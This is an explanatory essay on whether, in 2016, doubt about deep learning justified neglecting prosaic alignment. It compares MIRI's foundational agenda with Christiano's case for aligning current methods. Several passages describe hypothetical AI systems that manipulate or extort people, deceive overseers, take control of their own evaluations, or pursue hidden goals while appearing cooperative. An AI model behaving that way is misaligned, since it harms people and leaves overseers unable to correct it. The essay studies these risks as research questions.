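# Did uncertainty about deep learning justify neglecting prosaic alignment?

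## What prosaic alignment is and what the question was in 2016

Prosaic alignment is research on making advanced artificial intelligence (AI) pursue what its operators want, assuming it will be built with techniques researchers already know. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher at Berkeley and later at OpenAI, introduced the term in November 2016 and argued that the field should make this its largest focus. Until that year, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had concentrated on mathematical theories of reasoning and decision-making that were meant to apply to an AI regardless of its internal workings. Nobody knew at the time whether deep learning, the technique behind most of the recent progress, could lead to a machine with the general abilities of a person. People in the field have since argued about whether that uncertainty justified mostly neglecting prosaic alignment.

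### The basic terms

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. The alignment problem is how to build such a system. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, illustrate it with a team that asks a capable system for a plan to cure Parkinson's disease. The team might approve of a plan to rent computers and search efficiently through possible remedies, but probably not one to multiply robotic laboratories that run fast experiments and damage the biosphere. Either plan might find the cure, so an objective that mentions only the cure does not favor the harmless one. Simple attempts to add "without doing anything drastic" to the objective usually reward some other unwanted behavior.

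Deep learning is the training of large neural networks, programs with many adjustable numbers, by gradient descent. Gradient descent measures the network's error on some examples, shifts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. No programmer writes the rules that the finished network follows. Taylor and colleagues could already cite networks that captioned photographs, networks that played many different Atari games, and a program combining networks with a search procedure that had beaten a champion at Go.

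None of those systems could do another's job. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. A single such system could learn bookkeeping, draft a contract and plan a clinical trial.

Christiano defines prosaic AGI as AGI that people build without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. Suppose engineers take a reinforcement learning program like those of 2016, which learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. They run it on vastly more computing power, adjust its settings for some years, and end up with a machine that can do a scientist's work. This would be prosaic AGI because, although the engineers would have learned plenty about network design and training tricks, they would have learned nothing that changed anyone's basic picture of thinking. An AGI that grew out of deep learning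 but needed one deep new insight about intelligence would not be prosaic.

### Three agendas and how each chose its problems

A researcher who wanted to work on alignment in the second half of 2016 could pick from three published agendas. They covered many of the same topics and differed more in how those topics were chosen.

Agent foundations was the oldest of them. Soares and Fallenstein proposed to study highly reliable reasoning, tolerance of human error, and ways for a machine to learn what to value. One of their problems was naturalized induction. A standard mathematical model of learning, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff in 1964, places the learner outside the world it learns about, connected to it only by a stream of observations. Since a real AI runs on a computer inside the world, Soares and Fallenstein ask what the learning problem is for such a machine, which hypotheses it should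 consider, and how to score its success. In *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)*, an online question session of October 2016, MIRI's staff described the general form of their questions as "if we had capability X, how would we achieve outcome Y?", with practical computing limits set aside.

Rob Bensinger, MIRI's research communications manager, summed up the selection rule in MIRI's *New paper* (2016) as starting with the long-term problems that people understand least, since those probably need the most work and are most likely to change the overall picture. Two years before, Soares and Fallenstein had said they wanted problems that allowed immediate progress, that few others studied, that bore on aligned systems in particular, and that people could not safely leave to an AI. The rule is a little hard to reconcile with these criteria, because problems that nobody understands do not often allow immediate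 progress. Together, the two statements seem to mean that a researcher should take the most obscure of the neglected problems that can already be studied mathematically. On its overview page for the agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI explained that it focused on basic concepts and theory because little was known about how future systems would be designed.

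In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and four colleagues, including Christiano, started from existing machines. They worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and they wanted problems "ready for experimentation today". They framed safety as preventing accidents, meaning harmful behavior that a system's designers did not intend. Their examples involve an imaginary office-cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way, or disable its own vision so that it finds no mess. It has to tell a stray candy wrapper from a stray cellphone, although it can seldom ask the owner. It might also experiment with a wet mop near an electrical outlet, or clean an office with harsh materials that worked well on a factory floor.

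As Bensinger described it, Amodei and colleagues' rule was to start with the long-term problems that apply most to present systems, because the AI research community can most easily connect those to its existing work. They expected the results to help against both short-term and long-term risks. They also thought that one could discuss accidents productively without bringing in superintelligence, and that doing so could make the discussion needlessly speculative.

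MIRI's agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (AAMLS), lies between these two. When MIRI (2016) announced the program in May, it described its general research as agnostic about whether advanced AI would resemble present machine learning, the wider family of techniques that includes deep learning. It planned to spend about half of its effort on a narrower question: what if techniques similar in character to the present ones succeed in creating AGI? Taylor and colleagues set out eight topics, including measures of a system's impact on its surroundings, "mild" optimization (stopping once the task is done well enough), and the training of systems whose actions a human overseer can properly assess. They gave no single rule for choosing topics, but they preferred broad, little-explored ones to those with an established literature. They considered a solution unsatisfactory if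 it depended on the system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy.

One problem appears in all three agendas and shows how their different rules affected researchers' daily work. Taylor and colleagues retell an old parable about a neural network the US army trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The photographs of Soviet tanks were all taken on a sunny day and those of American tanks on a cloudy day, so the network learned to measure brightness. A good system would notice that its examples fit both distinctions and ask its user which one was intended.

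Soares and Fallenstein cared about this because they expected machines to learn human values from examples. A machine that has seen many happy people labeled "good" may also apply that label to simple animatronics that mimic happiness. Amodei and colleagues described the same difficulty in speech recognition, where systems trained on clean recordings do badly on noisy ones and are often confident in their mistakes. They proposed training a recognizer on a standard dataset and checking whether its stated confidence stays accurate on noisy and accented speech, which a graduate student with a dataset could have started doing right away.

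Jessica Taylor, who led the AAMLS program, wanted a guarantee. In the talk published as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, she explained "Knows What It Knows" learning, a framework that Li, Littman and Walsh published in 2008. It treats learning as a game. In each round the learner receives an input that has a true answer *y* between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a person would label a picture as a cat. The learner can output an estimate *ŷ*, but it loses the game if |*ŷ* − *y*| is greater than a fixed tolerance ε. Or it can abstain by outputting a symbol for "ambiguous", and then it sees a label. It must avoid losing without abstaining too often. One winning method is to keep every hypothesis that has done well so far and abstain whenever those hypotheses disagree by more than ε. This works with high probability if the set of hypotheses is small and finite or belongs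 to a simple linear class. The set must also contain the true hypothesis, and Taylor pointed out that the actual universe will not fit into any realistic learner's set. Such a guarantee is stronger than anything a speech experiment could provide, but the work is much further from producing a usable machine.

### Three claims that people run together

The AAMLS program concerned machine learning and took up half of MIRI's planned research, but Bensinger later objected to counting it as prosaic alignment. He separated three claims, which we can call feasibility, descent and usefulness. The first is that people can feasibly align prosaic AGI, the second is that techniques descended from current machine learning may produce AGI, and the third is that working with machine learning concepts and systems can improve our understanding of AGI alignment.

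Bensinger saw a large gulf between feasibility and the other two. In his view AAMLS rested on some combination of descent and usefulness, while it still supposed that anyone who wanted to align an AGI would need deep new insights into intelligence. On that account MIRI had no major program in prosaic alignment at all. The classification is open to some doubt. Several of the eight topics ask how to train a machine learning system so that it behaves as its operators intend, which is close to what Christiano had in mind, and MIRI credited him, along with Eliezer Yudkowsky, with seeding many of the initial ideas. Bensinger himself invited Taylor to say whether she disagreed. (MIRI did little of the planned work in the end, which limits how much hangs on the label.)

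Whatever one calls the research program, though, a person can accept descent and reject feasibility. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2014 that systems made of poorly understood heuristics might reach superintelligence for reasons nobody fully understands, and that people would then be unlikely to succeed in aligning them. A researcher in 2016 could have applied this to deep learning. After watching the Go matches, she might have given a 60 percent chance that a larger descendant of the Go program would become an AGI. She might also have thought that nobody would be able to tell what such a network was aiming at, or to correct it once it was cleverer than its makers. Her confidence in deep learning would then have given her no reason to take up prosaic alignment. If anything, it would have made her keener to find another way of building AI, or to persuade people not to build the dangerous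 kind.

Research on current machine learning could also be useful even if AGI does not descend from it. One assumption of Taylor's program was that future systems would probably look like more powerful versions of present ones, but she noted an alternative for readers who doubted this. They might expect AGI to differ from modern machine learning in most respects and still think that AGI's machine learning aspects are the easier ones to study now, and that later developments are unlikely to make them completely irrelevant. Taylor was not certain of her own assumptions. In slides used at a workshop that August, MIRI (2016) wrote more cautiously that future systems "might be" substantially similar to present ones.

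The question is whether, in 2016, doubt that deep learning would lead to AGI was enough by itself to justify doing little prosaic alignment. Researchers could also have had other reasons. Someone who thought prosaic AGI was impossible to align, for example, had a reason to leave it alone even if they were certain that deep learning would lead to AGI. To test that doubt alone, we can ask how much effort prosaic alignment deserved from someone who thought the work was feasible and didn't expect others to do it anyway, but who thought existing methods would probably not lead all the way to AGI. Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10 percent and thought that was enough, together with his other premises, to make prosaic alignment the field's largest focus.

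"Little" is also ambiguous, since it can describe the work of one institute or of the whole field. MIRI (2016) told its supporters in August that it worked on the most long-term and poorly understood parts of the problem, and that without it this part of the conversation would be almost entirely neglected. That is a respectable reason for a small organization to specialize, but it does not apply to the field as a whole. There, the same doubt about deep learning would have to explain why so few people anywhere were working on prosaic alignment.

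### Judging the decision apart from the outcome

The most capable AI systems of the following decade used deep learning, but that does not settle whether neglecting prosaic alignment was justified in 2016. A decision should be judged by the evidence available at the time, the probabilities that evidence supported, and what was at stake either way. Insuring a house can be a good decision even if the house never burns down. Soares and Fallenstein accepted something like this in advance about their own work. They wrote that by starting early they risked doing work that would prove irrelevant, but they judged the risk of making no preparations to be substantially larger. If their work did prove less relevant than they hoped, that alone does not show that they chose wrongly. The rise of deep learning alone also does not show that Christiano chose rightly, since he had claimed only a reasonable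 chance of prosaic AGI.

Outcomes are some evidence about earlier judgments. If a reader today thinks it equally plausible that the evidence of 2016 supported a 5 percent or a 30 percent chance of deep learning getting as far as it has, learning that it did should raise the reader's confidence in the higher figure from one half to six sevenths, or about 86 percent, because the event was six times as likely under that figure (0.30 ÷ 0.05). This is a real shift, but it rests on a single event. It also doesn't show how much effort a 30 percent chance would have warranted, and readers who know the outcome tend to find the old evidence clearer than it was.

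The evidence also changed quickly during these years. MIRI's first agenda dates from 2014, before a program using deep networks had beaten a champion at Go. By May 2016 the institute was citing progress in deep learning as its reason for a new research program. The Go result should therefore count in judging a decision to stay with foundations at the end of 2016, but not in judging the 2014 choice.

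## Christiano's 2016 case for working on current methods

In his essay of 19 November 2016, Christiano argued that nobody would know how to align a prosaic AGI and that researchers could start on the problem immediately. For these reasons, he said that prosaic AGI should "probably" be the field's largest focus. Much of the essay concerns what would happen if people built prosaic AGI, so a reader who thinks prosaic AGI is unlikely can still agree with that part. Its probability matters only when he discusses priorities.

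### A company that runs itself

Christiano thought that if prosaic AGI exceeded human ability, it would most likely come from reinforcement learning, since the other known frameworks would need new ideas to reach that level. (A network that learns by imitating people, for example, has no obvious way to outdo them.) His example of reinforcement learning is a decentralized autonomous organization, a business that software runs without human managers, with profit as the reward.

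With a powerful enough learning system, such an organization could outcompete human firms at a wide range of tasks. It could profit by making and selling cheaper widgets, but also by influencing government policy or by extorting and manipulating people. The shareholders can still collect the gains as long as they control its computers and its reward signal. The public probably benefits too while laws and institutions are strong enough to govern such organizations, even if the organizations reinvest everything they earn. As AI improves, though, these organizations become much more powerful than their owners or the police. The owners would then want a machine that represents their interests, but they only know how to train one to increase something measurable, such as profit. In 2016, nobody could write down a reward for doing what the shareholders really want.

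A reader later objected that rewards only adjust a system's thinking during training and do not become its goals, so a well-chosen schedule of rewards might produce a machine that does what people want. Christiano agreed that a system that collects a lot of reward need not be trying to collect it. But he did not think anyone knew how to choose rewards that would produce such a machine, and he invited anyone with a strategy to argue for it or demonstrate it. This is enough to support his 2016 argument, which depended only on no method being ready.

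People could respond by restricting powerful systems, either refusing to let them act autonomously or handicapping them until humans could control them. Christiano thought this would be precarious, because anyone who applied weaker restrictions would gain an economic advantage, and a few defectors might quickly overtake the honest majority. He compared the situation to that of nuclear weapons. He thought people would probably handle it, but he saw a significant risk of failure. That risk would be greater if AI progress were surprisingly fast, if politics were tense, or if there were enough spare computing power to run the new systems in large numbers immediately.

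Because of this pressure, Christiano wanted alignment to put developers at almost no disadvantage. In *Scalable AI control*, slides from the following January, Christiano (2017) described the task as taking any working "benchmark" AI and producing an aligned counterpart that is nearly as efficient. The method should also keep working as the benchmark's ingredients improve. If researchers could do this, nobody would have a reason to skimp on alignment.

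The danger in this story depends a good deal on competition, but not on how likely prosaic AGI is. A developer with no rivals could leave its system handicapped until the research was done. In a later interview, Christiano called competitive pressure, in some sense, the only reason there is a problem, though he guessed that about a third of the problem would remain without it because people want the benefits of AI quickly anyway.

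### Why wait to cross the bridge?

Someone who accepts all of this might still prefer to wait, because engineers may find out how to align a powerful system once they have one. Christiano replied that building prosaic AGI would, by definition, give alignment researchers no new ideas about intelligence. It would give them engineering details and experimental data, which he thought might let them work several times more efficiently. He did not think it would take them from having no idea how to proceed to understanding the problem.

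Christiano argued that alignment research lagged behind research on prosaic AGI in 2016. Programmers already had a reinforcement learning program that they could try to scale up to AGI. Alignment researchers had several appealing ideas but did not know what code would implement them, and they needed more good ideas just to know which experiments to run. If prosaic AGI had appeared the next day, he argued, people would have had to manage the precarious arrangement described above until that research was done.

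This is the basis of his answer to people who said that alignment work could wait until powerful AI was closer, or that nobody could do meaningful work without knowing what powerful AI would look like. If prosaic AGI is plausible, we may already know what it would look like, and researchers can try to align a scaled-up version of a program they already have. Any progress would show that they did not need to wait. If they cannot do any meaningful work on it, people may still be unable to when AGI arrives, which is a reason for alarm.

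The reply is good against the objection that the work is impossible today. It requires only that prosaic AGI is a serious possibility, and a 2 percent chance might be enough. The reply is weaker against the objection that the work will take less effort later, since Christiano conceded that it would go several times faster. Suppose a research program would take 40 researcher-years now and 10 once the systems exist. Waiting would save 30 researcher-years, and it would be the better plan if developers could be trusted to hold off until the research was done. Christiano's argument therefore depends again on competition, because competition makes a delay after AGI arrives so harmful.

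He also considered how early work might be wasted. He thought this would happen mainly if alignment were very easy, in which case researchers should be able to solve it quickly and move on. This overlooks the possibility that alignment is hard until researchers have the machine, and easy afterward. Christiano could answer that prosaic AGI brings few new ideas with it, but then his treatment of the easy case adds no independent support to that claim.

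Five years later, in an interview on Filan's AI safety podcast (Filan, 2021), he gave a further reason for not relying on experience. He compared AI systems to employees who care only about their performance reviews. A system might get a good weekly score by fooling its overseer, who notices a week later. The overseer can score it over a month instead, and this deals with every failure anyone has seen so far. Any remaining failure will take longer or be more elaborate than any seen before. In the most extreme cases, the systems might deceive people in a way that nobody can reverse, or take control of the reviews. People could therefore fix one problem after another without fixing the cause, and each fix might look reasonable.

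Christiano did expect experience with more powerful systems to settle some questions. In *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an August 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, he said people would learn whether systems behave well in order to betray their overseers later, despite modest efforts to prevent this, and whether systems acquire and exploit knowledge that simple overseers lack. That evidence is mostly about how hard the problem is, so expecting it is compatible with his 2016 claim that the arrival of AGI would not supply the solution. But he gave experience more weight in the interview than in the essay, and someone who expects to learn a problem's difficulty in ten years has some reason to save resources until then.

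### The cost of not knowing the details

Christiano expected the details of prosaic AGI to matter little at first. The existing alignment proposals depended only weakly on a system's architecture, its optimization method or the tricks that stabilize training. He thought any plausible approach would be a big accomplishment, even if it worked for only one setting of the unknown details, and that researchers could ask afterwards how sensitive it was to those details.

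He then considered the worst case, in which each possible design needs a completely different approach and work on one is useless for the rest. Someone who does not know the design can still work on the likeliest one, which has probability *p*. Each hour of that work is useful with probability *p*, so in expectation it achieves *p* times as much as an hour spent on an approach known to be right. Knowing the design in advance can therefore speed up the work by a factor of at most 1/*p*.

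If the most likely design has a probability of 25 percent, the limit is 1/0.25, or four, so an hour of work done without knowing the design is worth at least fifteen minutes of work done knowing it. The true loss would usually be smaller, since designs share features and some work on one carries over to another. Christiano added that the details most likely to be critical were large-scale decisions about architecture, where there are far fewer possibilities, so *p* should not be tiny.

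In the comments, a reader asked whether the formula should use the least likely possibility instead. The reader assumed that a field divides its effort in proportion to the probabilities. If a design with a 5 percent chance then turns out to be the real one, only a twentieth of the effort will have gone into it, and knowing in advance would have made the work twenty times faster. Christiano replied that he was thinking of the first additional unit of effort, which would go to the most likely design. He granted that someone unlucky might achieve radically less than if they had known the design in advance. The reader accepted this for a single person but pointed out that a group of researchers would cover several of the more likely approaches to reduce the risk, and the exchange ended in agreement.

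The numbers change somewhat for a whole field. If six designs have probabilities of 25, 20, 20, 15, 10 and 10 percent, a field that works only on the first has a 75 percent chance of producing nothing relevant. A field that divides its hours in proportion to the probabilities always produces something relevant, but on average only 18.5 percent of its hours go to the right design (the sum of the squared probabilities). Knowing the right design in advance would multiply its useful hours by about 5.4 on this measure, which is more than Christiano's limit of four.

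A group may still be right to divide its work among several designs, because the first hours on a neglected design often achieve more than the thousandth hour on a popular one. If it chooses the division that maximizes expected progress, it can expect at least as much progress as it would make by concentrating on one design. The limit of four then applies again to expected progress, but not to hours or to how far behind the group could be in an unlucky case.

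A larger difficulty is that this calculation accounts for uncertainty about which design prosaic AGI would use, but not for the chance that AGI will not be prosaic. If there is a 10 percent chance that AGI will be prosaic, and a 25 percent chance that prosaic AGI would use its most likely design, an hour spent on that design has a 2.5 percent chance of being relevant, and the limit rises from four to forty. So someone who doubts deep learning can accept the formula and still conclude that early work is a poor bet. To answer that person, Christiano needed the reasons he gave under the heading of importance.

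### Three reasons to work on it despite the doubt

Christiano began by putting the probability of prosaic AGI at more than 10 percent. He saw no convincing argument against it, and he thought the previous thirty years had shown that learning algorithms with plenty of computing power and data can do surprisingly well compared with methods that require people to understand how to think. These reasons support taking the possibility seriously, but they do not lead to 10 percent in particular. Many things are improbable even though there is no convincing argument against them. The record of learning algorithms is better evidence, but most of their successes were in narrow tasks, and people could reasonably disagree about how far those successes generalized.

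Christiano also considered the question from the perspective of 1990. He thought a forecaster forced to write down a concrete way for AGI to work could easily have put 10 to 20 percent on the cluster of possibilities he now called prosaic AGI. If asked to guess what prosaic AGI would look like, the forecaster could have put more like 20 to 40 percent on that cluster. By the formula above, ignorance of the details would then have reduced the value of a researcher's work in 1990 by a factor of at most 2.5 to 5, even with a quarter of a century to go.

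Christiano had already seen neural networks succeed when he made these estimates of what somebody could have believed, and he cited no forecast from the period. It is easy in hindsight to pick out the cluster that did well and forget how many others would have looked just as natural in 1990. The thought experiment makes it more plausible that people can sometimes describe a future technology well enough to work on it decades ahead, but it is weak evidence that the chance of prosaic AGI was above 10 percent.

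Christiano's next reason was that even if AGI turned out not to be prosaic, he thought aligning it would very likely have important similarities to aligning prosaic AGI. Whatever people built would probably use many of the same techniques, and they would have to deal with any problems those techniques caused either way. He also thought working with a concrete model already at hand was one of the best ways to make progress, even for a researcher sure that at least one qualitative change was still to come. Earlier that year, Jessica Taylor had given doubters a similar reason for studying machine learning.

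This part of the case barely depends on the probability of prosaic AGI if much of the work would remain useful without it. Suppose that half would. With a 10 percent credence in prosaic AGI, the expected useful share of the work is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 55 percent. With a 1 percent credence, it is still 50.5 percent. If only a twentieth of the work would remain useful, the shares are 14.5 and about 6 percent, so the credence matters much more. A person who doubted deep learning therefore had to estimate how much of the work would transfer before concluding anything about priorities, and Christiano gave no number for this.

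Christiano's later remarks on transfer are more guarded. According to a note on his slides from January 2017, the problem is different for each possible AI. In 2019, AI Impacts asked him to suppose that prosaic AI would not lead to AGI. He said that his solution might then be totally useless, or might share subproblems with the one people needed, and he leaned toward thinking they would have a good deal in common. Aligning expert systems, which reason with hand-written rules, seemed to him to involve much of the same reasoning as aligning systems that learn. But he doubted that the final algorithm would look like anything he could write down at the time. He expected an understanding of the subproblems to carry over, and the value of that is harder to judge in advance.

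His last reason was that alignment research matters more if powerful AI arrives soon, and AI that arrives soon is more likely to be prosaic, since there will have been less time to discover something else. If prosaic AGI was possible, he saw a significant chance of broadly human-level AGI within 10 to 20 years. He guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps 10 times as important if AI came within 15 years as if it came later.

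He based the factor of 10 on simple heuristics about diminishing returns, which he did not spell out. One such heuristic is that each doubling of the total work on a problem produces about the same amount of progress. Under this heuristic, an hour of work is worth a tenth as much if the field will have done ten times as much work by the time AGI arrives. That could easily happen in a small, young field with several decades to grow.

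To see the effect on priorities, suppose that AGI will come eventually, with a 10 percent chance that it comes within 15 years. Suppose also that prosaic AGI has a 10 percent chance overall, half of it within those 15 years. These probabilities are only illustrative, but the values in the third column follow Christiano's guess.

| Kind of AGI | Probability | Value of a relevant hour now | Product |
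|---|---|---|---|
| Within 15 years, prosaic | 5% | 10 | 0.50 |
| Within 15 years, other | 5% | 10 | 0.50 |
| Later, prosaic | 5% | 1 | 0.05 |
| Later, other | 85% | 1 | 0.85 |

The products add up to 1.90, and the two prosaic rows contribute 0.55 of that, or 29 percent. Prosaic AGI, with a 10 percent chance, therefore gets almost three times that weight in deciding what to work on. If the factor were three instead of ten, its weight would be about 17 percent. If the overall chance of prosaic AGI were 1 percent, divided between the periods in the same way, its weight would be about 3 percent. The timing argument can increase the weight of prosaic AGI, but the weight stays small for someone who thinks prosaic AGI is very unlikely.

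The argument also fails unless early AGI is more likely to be prosaic than late AGI. If the chance of AGI being prosaic were 10 percent in both periods, the factor of 10 would apply equally to prosaic and other kinds, and the weight would fall back to 10 percent. Christiano's assumption is reasonable, since known techniques have a head start on unknown ones. It implies that someone who learned that AGI would not be prosaic should usually expect it to come later. Yet when AI Impacts asked him about that case, he said that his expected dates would shift a lot, but that he had no strong view on whether they would become earlier or later. It would depend on exactly what he had learned. News of a breakthrough in some rival method, for instance, would rule out prosaic AGI and bring AGI closer. This does not contradict the essay, but he seems to have been less sure of the link between prosaic and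 early AGI than his argument about timing suggests.

His later estimates are consistent with treating early AGI as unlikely but deserving extra weight. In 2021 he told Filan there was a 5 to 10 percent chance that within 10 years AI systems could make most of what people do much, much faster, rising to 25 percent within 20 years and 50 percent within 40. The 10-year period ends in 2031, 15 years after the essay. In the 2019 interview he gave another reason to give the early case extra weight. He estimated that misaligned AI would reduce the future's expected value by about 10 percent, and thought the loss would be larger if AI came soon.

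### Does this make it the largest focus?

Together these reasons make a strong case that somebody should have been working on prosaic alignment in 2016. Showing that it deserved priority also requires comparing it with what the people doing it would otherwise have worked on.

The case for prosaic alignment is much stronger than the case for research on any other specific design for AGI. Prosaic alignment could be the largest focus without being a majority of the work, and no rival design was as concrete. If prosaic AGI had a 10 percent probability and the other 90 percent was divided among dozens of possibilities that nobody could describe yet, prosaic AGI could still be the largest single target, and researchers could do little about any one of the others.

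Agent foundations was a different kind of rival, because its supporters meant it to apply to any architecture. They could accept Christiano's 10 percent credence, and even the extra weight from timing, and reply that their work would be relevant in those cases and all others. His arguments from credence and timing do not rebut this. Against agent foundations, he claimed that prosaic alignment was unusually tractable, because researchers could study it almost as well in 2016 as they could with AGI in front of them, and that concrete models are the best place to make progress. Both claims are about how research succeeds, and a person could accept or reject them whatever they thought of deep learning. He also replied to the objection, common at MIRI, that prosaic alignment was infeasible.

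Christiano also left out how many people were already working on each problem. Diminishing returns, which he used to compare early and late AGI, apply to the choice between research programs too. In 2016 they probably helped his case, since so few people worked on prosaic alignment. But to argue that it should be the largest focus, he needed to explain when people should stop moving to it from other problems.

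In the 2019 interview, Christiano supposed that thorough preparation might cut the damage from misaligned AI from 10 percent of the future's value to 5 percent, and that one more person could easily contribute a thousandth of that improvement. That person would then save one part in 20,000 of the future's value, which he called a good deal, although he admitted that he had made up the 10 percent. Someone who discounted the figure tenfold for doubts about deep learning would still get one part in 200,000, a remarkable amount for one career. But a researcher in agent foundations could make the same calculation for their own work. When the stakes are this large, nearly any relevant research looks worth doing, so we cannot use the size of the stakes to decide which kind should come first.

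Christiano ended his 2016 essay more modestly than the priority claim suggests. He wrote that prosaic AGI was conceivable and a very appealing target for alignment research, and that for now these arguments motivated him to focus on it. The essay's evidence supports that conclusion well, but it supports a large shift of effort across the field only for readers who also share his views on transfer or on how to do research.

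In the later interviews, Christiano kept his focus on learning systems and gave much the same reasons for it. He told AI Impacts that he worked on them mostly because they seemed reasonably likely to lead to AGI, were likely to have a lot in common with whatever did, and would probably play a part even if other techniques did too. By 2021 he was putting more emphasis on method. Filan asked him about researchers who want to understand basic concepts, such as what an agent is, before they try to solve alignment. Christiano said he would rather work on a definite problem until he needed a concept he lacked, such as a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power should think. He would then know what he wanted from the theory. He thought that starting with the concepts was "not totally crazy at all" and was the right approach in some domains. He allowed that whether alignment was one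 of them might depend on facts about AI.

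## The case for foundational research first

MIRI's researchers started with the concepts. Jessica Taylor explained their reasons in two accounts from early 2017, both of which MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) mentions. She sympathized with both sides and was somewhat optimistic about Christiano's approach. She described the disagreement as being about whether to align "messy" AGI, such as a system that gradient descent finds, or to develop "principled" AGI from theories similar to Bayesian probability, the standard mathematics of revising beliefs on new evidence. By "MIRI" she mostly meant Eliezer Yudkowsky, Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares, and Soares confirmed that the reasons she listed were close to some of his own main intuitions.

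Taylor thought the two sides agreed about the danger but disagreed about what researchers should do next. Both believed that a highly intelligent system can have a silly goal, and that it will tend to gather resources and deceive its operators whatever its goal is. Both also expected that a fix for one failure would usually lead to another unintended solution.

### Turning confusion into algorithms

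The central intuition on Taylor's list is that people who are confused about how thinking works can often resolve the confusion by asking which algorithm would produce it. She calls this a cognitive reduction, and her example is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's treatment of free will. A program that chooses by working out the consequences of each option has to treat all of them as open, even though its code determines which one it will pick. Understanding that program explains much of why choices feel free. Taylor thought most people never look for such a reduction and instead set the confusion aside.

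In a talk at Google, published as MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, Soares described a test for this kind of confusion: whether you could write the program you want if you had an arbitrarily large computer. You could write a perfect chess program this way, by having it lay out every possible continuation and work backward to see whether white can force a win. He said people could not have done this before Claude Shannon's early paper on computer chess, because they lacked the idea as well as a fast machine. Soares thought alignment was still in that position. Even with unlimited computing power, he could not have written a smarter-than-human system that puts a strawberry on a plate without catastrophic side effects. He could have used AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent with unlimited computing power, to write a system that changed the future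 drastically, but he could not have chosen the direction. He concluded that people were more confused about alignment than about capabilities.

Taylor's example of a hidden confusion is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about mathematical facts that nobody has computed yet. One such fact is whether some extremely distant digit of π is a 7. The answer follows from the definition of π, so ordinary probability theory requires a probability of either 0 or 1. But a person who cannot compute the digit would sensibly say about 10 percent, and would revise that after learning something relevant. A theory of logical uncertainty would explain how to set and revise such probabilities. Engineers could instead train a neural network to predict mathematical facts, perhaps accurately, but Taylor wrote that the confusion would then be inside the black box of whatever the network had learned to do.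 She thought this was why MIRI expected ordinary AI research to be an inefficient way to learn about the confusing parts of intelligence.

The example shows that a method can perform well without anyone understanding it. It is less clear whether safety requires understanding. If people can check enough of the network's answers, they may not need a theory of how it reached them. This is harder for tasks whose answers take a lot of work to check. Taylor called a task a "learning problem" if people could score an answer with less than about two weeks of work. People's rules of reasoning also work beyond such problems, since astronomers make good predictions about galaxies they can observe only indirectly. A brute-force search might find equally good rules by testing programs on small tasks, but the programs it finds might have aims of their own. Christiano mostly agreed with this worry and favored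 foundational work on it, although he would have done that work differently. Taylor counted this as real progress in the dispute.

Taylor also thought that people who understand a system's design can explain why the system is aligned. Her example was minimax, the rule of choosing the move whose worst outcome is best. If a chess program uses minimax, its designer can say that it moved a rook for the same reason a careful player would, because the opponent's best reply to any other move would have left it worse off. The designer of a neural network can say only that training favored networks that won. She wrote that if nobody has resolved the confusions about intelligence, we need a very different explanation of why the AI is aligned, and that it is hard to imagine one.

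Christiano proposed an alternative in which a person could spend a day checking a decision that an AI made in one second, with help from other AI systems, provided that only a small fraction of decisions needed checking. If that worked, the operators would have reason to trust the AI's decisions without a theory of its reasoning. Taylor's intuition is therefore persuasive only if proposals like this fail.

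### Reasoning that the designers never wrote

Taylor's other account divides a system's reasoning into two levels. The designers understand the top-level reasoning but not the subsystem reasoning it produces. In AlphaGo, the program that had beaten a champion at Go, the top level included a search through possible moves, practice against itself and gradient descent. The subsystem reasoning was whatever the network did to suggest a move, perhaps some kind of prediction about what would follow.

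She then gave MIRI's main concern as an argument:

1. The first AI systems powerful enough to change the world's situation decisively will be good at planning, which includes predicting people and carrying out plans over months or years.
2. Ordinary AI development will not produce good planning at the top level.
3. So the good planning in those systems will be in the subsystems.
4. Planning that arises there will probably come with a more or less random goal, which will not match human interests.
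5. So ordinary development will lead to powerful systems with the wrong goals, and to catastrophe.

The third step follows from the first two, but the others are open to doubt. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher whose conversation with Taylor had prompted the account, was most skeptical of the first step. He thought the first decisive systems might plan well only within limited domains, as AlphaGo reasons about moves but has no conception of the physical world. He was also unsure about the fourth step, because selecting systems that do a task well might push their goals toward something reasonable. Taylor, who was also unsure, replied that selection might not constrain the goal much, since agents with very different final goals have similar reasons to perform well. Systems with random goals might do exactly what their trainers want for as long as that helps them.

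The argument also leaves several ways to avoid the problem. People could use limited AI systems as tools and do the long-range planning themselves, although this might be much less effective. They could hope that top-level reasoning continues to control the system, as she thought it did in AlphaGo. They could try to align the subsystems, which was Christiano's plan. Or they could look for a simple core of good reasoning and make sure developers built AI around it, which was the purpose of MIRI's work. Even if that succeeded, someone would still have to give the system the right objective.

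Soares corrected Taylor's description of MIRI as believing that a simple core of good reasoning was important for AI capabilities. He did think that good reasoning has a simple description, and that people who understood it could build systems where the reasoning happens in the open. But he expected that people could build highly capable systems without understanding it. He said he would be noticeably less worried if that understanding were necessary, presumably because nobody could then build a dangerous AGI without it. He was worried partly because methods that nobody understood might succeed, so his case for foundational research did not rest on a belief that deep learning would fail.

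### Where doubt about deep learning matters

Foundational research had three attractions, and doubt about deep learning affects each differently. One is generality. If nobody knows what kind of AGI people will build, a theory of reasoning that holds for any design is useful. MIRI pointed to earlier cases of theory preceding practice. Future of Life Institute's *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda* mentions Butler Lampson, a computer scientist who used toy models to study covert channels two decades before anyone observed them in the wild. Covert channels are ways for programs to leak information through something not meant for communication.

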